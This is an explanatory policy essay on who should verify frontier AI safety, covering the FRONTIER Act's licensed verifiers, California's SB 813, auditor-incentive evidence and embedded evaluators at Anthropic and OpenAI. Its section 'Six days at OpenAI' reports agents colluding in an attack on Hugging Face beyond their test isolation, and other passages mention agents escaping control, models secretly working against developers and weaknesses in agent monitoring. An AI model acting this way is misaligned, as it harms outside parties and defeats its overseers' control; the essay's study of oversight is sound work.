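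A developer that breaks its own framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. This gives companies a reason to promise less. To guard against that, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for all frameworks and an IVO judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough. A developer in the middle tier would face only the minimum requirements.

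### What an applicant must show

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. Suppose that Heron's developer is very large and that an invented testing firm, Kestrel, wants to assess it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Kestrel must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
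- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
- any subcontractors it intends to use
- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work

To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that Kestrel has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. They must also find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models Kestrel assesses reach acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

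That second finding would be hard to make. Kestrel can recommend a correction but cannot make the developer adopt it, and no feasible number of tests could establish the probability of a rare catastrophe. An official who took "ensure" literally could not license anyone, while one who read it more loosely would have wide discretion over which methods were good enough. The bill does not specify test methods, but an official would still have to approve those in each applicant's plan. A cautious official might favour plans that resemble those already approved, and competing verifiers could then end up using much the same tests.

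The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing one with the capacity to take on the work. If no IVO qualified, or the few that did were fully booked, this duty would not begin and the developers would have only the compliance audit. Congress would learn of a shortage from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on its behalf and would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs and any barriers to entering the market.

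Kestrel could hire a specialist laboratory for assessments it lacks the expertise to do itself, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons. The specialist would be subject to the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and Kestrel would remain fully responsible for the assessment. Using specialists could help smaller verifiers enter the market. It could also leave several competing IVOs relying on the same few specialists, which would make a second opinion less independent than it looked.

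### From a bad assessment to a correction

Once Kestrel has a client, it decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. It examines the models that the developer uses internally as well as those the developer sells. The bill entitles Kestrel to unredacted materials and requires it to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. If a developer withheld important records, the Under Secretary could therefore learn of it from the report.

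Suppose Kestrel concludes that the developer's monitoring would miss an agent that gets out of its control during a long task. It recommends that the developer monitor every such task. The bill lays down what happens next:

1. Kestrel sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells Kestrel in writing what it has done or intends to do.
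3. Within another seven days, Kestrel gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with Kestrel's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Suppose the developer replies that it will monitor only one long task in ten, and Kestrel's opinion is that this is inadequate. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow Kestrel's advice. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day if it fails to retain an IVO, denies the IVO access or doesn't submit its response, but it can refuse the advice without breaking any of these rules if its response is honest and on time. A company could therefore be fined heavily for breaking a promise in its framework, but not fined at all for rejecting an expert's finding that the framework is too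 weak.

The Under Secretary could narrow this gap. The licensing rules must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might make some of an IVO's recommendations binding. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections. Publicity might help too, although the developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or its methods of preventing risks. Officials can challenge redactions they think are too broad.

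The bill provides a faster route for the worst cases. If Kestrel determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order. Kestrel would have to decide what counts as imminent, because the bill defines the word only as "present or impending". A model with a steady 1 in 200 chance per year of causing a catastrophe might fail the benefit test, even though a catastrophe would be unlikely within days.

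Fathom supports the bill but names the government's limited powers between a bad report and an emergency as a priority for improvement. It wants the government to have a wider range of powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, an IVO's findings on most problems would have roughly the force of well-informed public criticism.

### When a verifier loses its licence

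The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write rules that require revoking a verifier's license on any of six findings. Four concern the verifier's conduct: its plan was misleading, it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, it lost its independence from the industry, or it failed to meet its legal duties. A fifth is that new technology has made its methods obsolete.

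The sixth is closest to the idea of a regulatory market. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified do not mitigate catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless it shows that it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer ignored them. Fathom describes this as making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Catastrophes are too rare, though, for the state to rely much on outcomes when judging verifiers. Suppose Kestrel is lax and approves five models, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 78% chance that none of the five causes one in ten years. In that case, Kestrel would look as successful as a careful verifier, and would probably attract more clients.

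An official can make the finding before any accident, because it concerns the adequacy of the safeguards. The Under Secretary may also order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. A second assessment would be a good way to catch a verifier that ran its tests badly or ignored the results. It would be less useful if Kestrel and the second assessor agreed on the test results but disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe, because the Under Secretary would then have to decide which judgement was lax.

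The exception for ignored advice might also encourage defensive reporting. Recommendations take little effort to make, so a verifier could protect its licence by listing every correction it can think of, including many that would make no difference to safety. The developer would then have more trouble telling which ones mattered. An official could ask verifiers to rank their recommendations, but the bill leaves such details to the regulations.

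The bill would make an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, if it was licensed at the time of the assessment. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines or recommendations could not be guilty of such misconduct. If a catastrophe destroyed $2 billion of a company's property but injured no one, the company could not sue the verifier, even for deliberate misconduct.

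A sensible reason for some immunity is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any testing firm could pay or insure, so without protection there might be no applicants. But the immunity also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful, when their clients already prefer leniency. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in a report but sets no fine for doing so, so the main sanction is losing its licence.

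Ball's proposal thus gives legal protection to the developer, while the FRONTIER Act gives it to the verifier. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could lose that protection if its certificate turned out to be worthless. When a verifier loses its licence under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier's business suffers, but the developer only has to find another verifier and loses no legal protection. The developer therefore has less reason to ask whether a verifier is strict enough to keep its licence.

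### How the bill has changed

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of about 270 pages that the two representatives published on 4 June 2026. They later divided it into 11 bills, according to Saxena, and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presented the draft as a way to apply the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers nationwide.

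Under the June plan, described in Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, licensed IVOs would have audited whether large frontier developers complied with the law and assessed how well they were reducing risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would have issued the licences. The July bill gives licensing to a new Under Secretary for AI Security and leaves compliance checks to auditors who need no licence.

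It also reserves the IVO for much bigger companies. The June duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that earns $600 million a year takes in $1.8 billion over 36 months, well short of the $5 billion that would now classify it as very large. Under the June duties, an IVO would have judged its safeguards, but under the July bill it would need only a compliance audit. The change reduces the work for a group of verifiers that hardly exists yet, but leaves more developers without an assessment of whether their plans are any good.

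The two versions also treat state laws differently. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The July bill has no expiry date, but it blocks new state duties on developers only where they concern transparency, outside checks and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this narrowing won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft. The three-year version still attracts criticism. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, as saying on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

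In 2026 Illinois passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, that provides for outside audits. Rep. Trahan's office lists it among the state laws that the July bill's clause is aimed at. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the federal audit and the IVO would replace such requirements, including any stricter ones.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would reverse this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that federal law would become a floor, so more protective state laws would remain in force. A developer might then have to satisfy both a federally licensed IVO and a stricter state auditor. Technology companies object to the cost of following different rules in different states. Supporters of a floor can reply that a second auditor with different methods may notice what the first missed, and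 that states could try stricter checks while the federal market develops.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI largely without people. That would better suit a verifier that continuously monitors a company than one that tests finished products. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

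Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so she may have to reintroduce hers in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority. It may also have to compete with another bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a federal floor.

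### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, in which independent verification organisations would assess AI systems and models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it the first such law in the United States. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The agency would also convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

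Like Ball's proposal, an earlier version of SB 813, from 2025, offered developers protection from liability in return for certification. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office mentions no such protection in its account of the signed law. Without such protection, people harmed by a certified model can still sue, but developers lose their strongest reason to seek certification voluntarily.

Customers might supply another reason. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy Heron unless an IVO had assessed it, just as many companies already ask their suppliers for security certificates. An insurer might offer a lower premium. These buyers would want to know whether Heron stays within its limits in ordinary work. The California scheme, which concerns the potential safety risks of AI systems and not only catastrophes, may therefore suit them better than the FRONTIER Act. How well it serves them will depend on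 the standards that the working groups identify. A buyer who pays for strict assessment would also counter the pressure on verifiers from a developer who wants an easy pass, but only if the buyer can tell a strict assessment from a lax one.

Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a lighter option, a public register of people and firms that audit AI. A register helps customers find an auditor and check who it is, but being listed is weaker evidence of competence than a licence that an official grants after examining the auditor's methods. A register would still give a regulator information it needs before designing a licence, such as how many auditors exist and what they do.

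The lightest arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which lets each company choose its auditor. The accord could start sooner than a scheme that has to wait for regulations, and later licensing rules might draw on experience with it. But its auditors would hold no licence that the state could revoke if they went easy on a client.

| Arrangement | Who approves the verifier | What the verifier checks | Is it compulsory? | What follows a bad finding |
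|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | The government | Whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care | No | The developer has no certificate and so no protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Nobody, though the bill requires competence and independence | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Yes, for large developers | A public summary, recommendations and possible fines |
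| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | The Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate for catastrophic risk | Yes, for very large developers | Recommended corrections, and referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent |
| California SB 813 | A state framework under the Government Operations Agency | Potential safety risks of AI systems and models | No | Mainly the reaction of customers and insurers |
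| White House accord | Nobody; each company chooses its auditor | The companies that signed | No | No legal penalty |

California's scheme might survive even the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That bill would block state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a voluntary assessment arguably imposes none. If the scheme survives, Kestrel could hold a federal licence to judge whether Heron's developer guards against catastrophe. It could also take part in the California scheme, where it might test how often Heron leaves its folder. A customer told only that Kestrel had approved Heron's developer would need to ask which assessment Kestrel had carried out.

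## Who should certify: the developer, a private firm or a public agency?

A licence would entitle Kestrel, a private firm, to assess Heron's developer. Alternatively, the developer could itself vouch for Heron, or a public agency could test Heron with its own staff.

| | The developer | A private firm | A public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Can pay specialists more than a government can | Knows most about weapons and hostile states, but struggles to hire AI specialists |
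| Access | Complete | Whatever the developer or a law allows | Whatever a law allows, with penalties for refusal |
| Independence | None | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | No client to lose, but open to political pressure and lobbying |
| Security clearance | Some staff may hold one | Possible, but slow to get | Already has cleared staff |
| Accountability | To its owners and the courts | To its clients, and to a licensing authority if there is one | To the legislature and the courts |
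| Cost | Lowest, because it tests the model anyway | A fee, usually from the developer | Taxes or a levy on developers |

A developer's internal checks can matter even though they aren't independent. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes testimony that OpenAI's safety and security committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no resistance. But outsiders know little about when or why the committee made these requests, so they can't tell whether it should have acted more often.

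### Who wants which certifier

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the most detailed case for a public agency. ARI says that all three leading developers have recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. It would accept government-approved private checkers, but insists that "no arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute" for public authority.

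ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners at first carry out both the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, they could take over much of the compliance work. The government would never delegate the adequacy assessment, because it also shapes the next round of safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave that assessment to a private IVO.

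Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants government reviews, and has introduced a bill to require them. MeriTalk reported that he said at an event on 17 November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. Clearances matter for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, since the tester may need to compare its answers with secret information. Testers don't need them to check whether Heron stays in its folder. Private firms can also get their staff cleared, as defence contractors do, so the lack of clearances is more a reason to delay private certification than a permanent objection to it.

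ARI expects the opposite shortage of capacity. It thinks the government could maintain deep expertise but probably couldn't keep examining every developer in every area of risk, so it might need private firms to handle the volume. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has also questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise. All these views may be right, because agencies and private firms would have to hire from the same small group of specialists.

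The European Union combines public authority with outside expertise. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that the EU established in June 2026 under the AI Act. The experts don't certify anything, but they can start an inquiry without the developer's consent by alerting the European Commission to a specific risk from a model. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers of investigation.

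Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI objects that no proposal, from the companies or anyone else, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The companies' dealings with outside testers suggest what role they prefer testers to have. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. On that view, the developer makes the safety claim and the outsider helps to support or challenge it.

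MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google pilot in which the company can't see an outside evaluator's prompts, so it can't train a model on them or prepare answers. This would suit a test of Heron's folder limit, but it would help much less with an assessment that needs staff interviews, training records and internal documents, because the developer still decides whether to provide them.

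### Auditors who no longer depended on their clients

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested whether auditors become more honest if their clients no longer choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

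The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would often cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

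The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
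- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors working under it also reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) higher, relative to the repeat measurements, than auditors under the old rules did. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

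Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that each change needs the others. An auditor assigned at random might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. If measurements were repeated but auditors weren't assigned at random, an auditor who wanted more work would still have a reason to be lenient. Neither change would help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Duflo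 and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

They warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The comparison with AI works best when a second tester can repeat a measurement. A state laboratory could give Heron 2,000 new tasks, count the breaches and compare its result with Kestrel's. It couldn't check a judgement that Heron's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year in this way, because there is no measurement to repeat. Better incentives would make Kestrel more likely to give its honest opinion, but that opinion could still be wrong.

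Re-checking a sample of audits also reveals more when there are many audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, so a 20% sample soon exposed a dishonest auditor. If Kestrel has two clients and reports on each twice a year, repeating 20% of its reports would mean less than one re-check a year. A regulator would have to repeat most of Kestrel's work, or at least many individual tests within each report, to learn as much about Kestrel.

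Honest reports also reduced pollution because plants expected penalties. The FRONTIER Act would not directly fine a developer for rejecting an IVO's advice. Fixing the verifier's incentives under such a law might therefore make reports more honest but change developers' conduct only a little.

### The regulator's representatives at Boeing

Aviation provides a cautionary example of a different arrangement, in which a manufacturer's employees certify parts of its product on the regulator's behalf. The FAA authorises some of Boeing's engineers to do this while they remain on Boeing's payroll. After the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, several official inquiries examined how this arrangement had handled MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

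*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (US Department of Transportation Inspector General, 2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign aviation officials, similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

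The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, was more critical of the delegation itself. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of such employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

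These findings are strong evidence against letting Heron's developer certify Heron on the government's behalf. They are less relevant to Kestrel, which would be a separate firm with other clients. The inquiries also cannot show what would have happened if FAA staff had done all the work themselves. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so a public agency can also give way to the company it regulates.

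The more general lesson for AI is that a supervisor needs to know enough to judge for itself which features are important. The FAA could not ask the right questions about MCAS because it depended on Boeing to tell it which features were important. An agency that licensed Kestrel and then only read its reports could end up in the same position. In December 2020 Congress let delegation continue but gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could represent it, and restricted delegation for safety-critical design features until the agency had reviewed the assumptions behind them.

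### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a cybersecurity test. It then let in three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the conditions of their work in unusual detail. Their investigation is the best example so far of what outsiders can do inside an AI company by invitation.

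They spent six days on the premises, four more than planned, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 records, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

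They also checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many records were missing. Any auditor could use this method when a developer chooses the evidence, as long as there is a second set of data to compare it with. Here, though, OpenAI had supplied both sets.

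The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, or search the company's systems directly. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were sound. An adequacy assessor would need to examine all four of these. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that an investigation covering such matters could take weeks or months.

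The three researchers could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Those agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. They found no case in which Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits to run the company's models and used about $400,000 worth. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, supplied the tool and paid for its use. The credits gave the researchers less reason to be lenient than a fee would have, since they were spent on the inquiry itself. But the researchers would have had to read far less without the credits and the much higher usage limits OpenAI granted during the later visits, so a company that can cut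 off an auditor's tools has some control over what the auditor finds.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but not a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

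Wijk and colleagues also worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and they acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company may need its goodwill to be invited back. A legal right of access would solve that problem.

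### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Three months later, both companies have agreements with outside evaluators, but the terms are very different.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. The choice is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators,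 which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists as expertise, independence (including from financial ties), deep access and freedom to publish. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but as a business partner it still has a reason to want favourable findings.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic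 and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms of each agreement, and all four are narrower than METR's agreement with Anthropic:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
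| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Only that run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer without detection | Six people for four months; needs approval to speak with most staff |
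| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. An auditor who reads only the documents a company selects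 may never learn about engineers' concerns that those documents leave out. The House committee's evidence on the 737 MAX shows how much that can matter.

Apollo can't publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

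Access to staff is of limited use to evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way other employees may well be more cautious with evaluators. Legal protection for employees who answer an evaluator's questions would help more than an invitation to speak freely.

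OpenAI has told its critics that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its assessors have barely started, so it is too early to judge their work. METR has produced results more quickly in other projects. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. In a separate three-week exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. That work was valuable, and OpenAI had allowed it voluntarily.

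Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but no such authority backs them. They can tell the public about a danger, but they can't certify a model or require the company to withdraw it.

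### Remedies for conflicts of interest

**Random assignment** most directly limits a developer's freedom to shop for a lenient verifier. A regulator couldn't draw from every licensed firm, because an expert in computer security may know nothing about biological viruses. It could draw from the firms qualified to assess a particular risk, but in the early years there might be only one or two. For a mature market, ARI suggests a compromise in which the developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. The chosen firm would then know that a firm the developer hadn't picked was assessing the same risk. However, if both firms hired the same specialist laboratory, they could make the same mistake.

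**Pooled fees** do little on their own. ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay verifiers. But if developers still choose their verifiers, a strict firm can lose work. Gujarat combined its fund with random assignment of auditors, so an auditor's income didn't depend on pleasing the plant. A pool is more useful for independent inquiries like METR's, where it could pay for computing without investigators having to ask the company under investigation.

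ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, and adjust the cap to the size of the market. The adjustment is necessary because, if only four developers have to buy assessments, a firm that does no other work must earn at least 25% of its revenue from one of them. A 10% cap would exclude every such specialist firm and favour large consultancies, which may have other business with the same developers.

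**Rotation** has a weaker record. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because an auditor who leaves one client still wants a reputation for leniency with the next. Rotation can stop evaluators from becoming too close to a company, which is a risk when they sit among its staff for months. But it also loses knowledge of the company. METR's researchers substantially revised their understanding each time they returned to OpenAI. A rule could reduce this loss by requiring only part of the team to change each year, so that some members always know the company.

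**Re-checks by the state** make the other remedies more credible because they test whether a verifier's results are true. ARI would have the government permanently do some of the examinations in every risk area, even if private verifiers flourished. This would keep its examiners in practice and give it results to compare with those of private firms. Of the remedies, re-checks also best fit the lesson of the 737 MAX, since officials who test models themselves are more likely to notice what a report has left out. The statutory ban on financial ties between an IVO and the AI industry would help too, but it can't reveal when an honest firm has tested a model poorly.

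A private laboratory could do the testing for a limit like Heron's well enough, provided the developer neither chose the laboratory nor controlled its pay and the state repeated a good share of the tests. Testing whether a model helps with weapons requires people with clearances, so a public agency or a cleared contractor should do it. The adequacy of safeguards against catastrophe is the hardest case to certify. Private experts can supply evidence, but the decision also depends on how much risk the public should bear. ARI has the better argument on this point, and a public authority should make the decision and answer for it. That authority might not be independent either. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration has been preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", so the authority would need published standards and court review of its decisions.

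Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used $400,000 in computing credits, so fifty inquiries of that size a year would use $20 million. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for very large companies spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and could pay for all fifty with about 0.6% of that. Qualified people are much scarcer. The OpenAI inquiry left three researchers with more than a thousand pages of machine-written analysis and too little time to check it.

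## Who may stop a release, and on what grounds?

In June 2026 the US government held back the newest models of two companies, although Congress had never passed a law on when officials may do that. It did so through export controls against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. In both cases officials were worried that the models might help hackers, not about whether they reliably do what their users ask.

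### The order of 2 June

The White House abruptly postponed a late-May signing of an executive order on advanced AI, to which executives from the leading companies had been invited. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the text that President Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the postponed order.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could use the framework to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and to help choose those partners.

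The order states that its section on classified tests and the voluntary framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another section preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary arrangements with wide participation tend to become expected practice, and that developers might not know in advance whether their models met a classified threshold.

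### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before it let any foreign person use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

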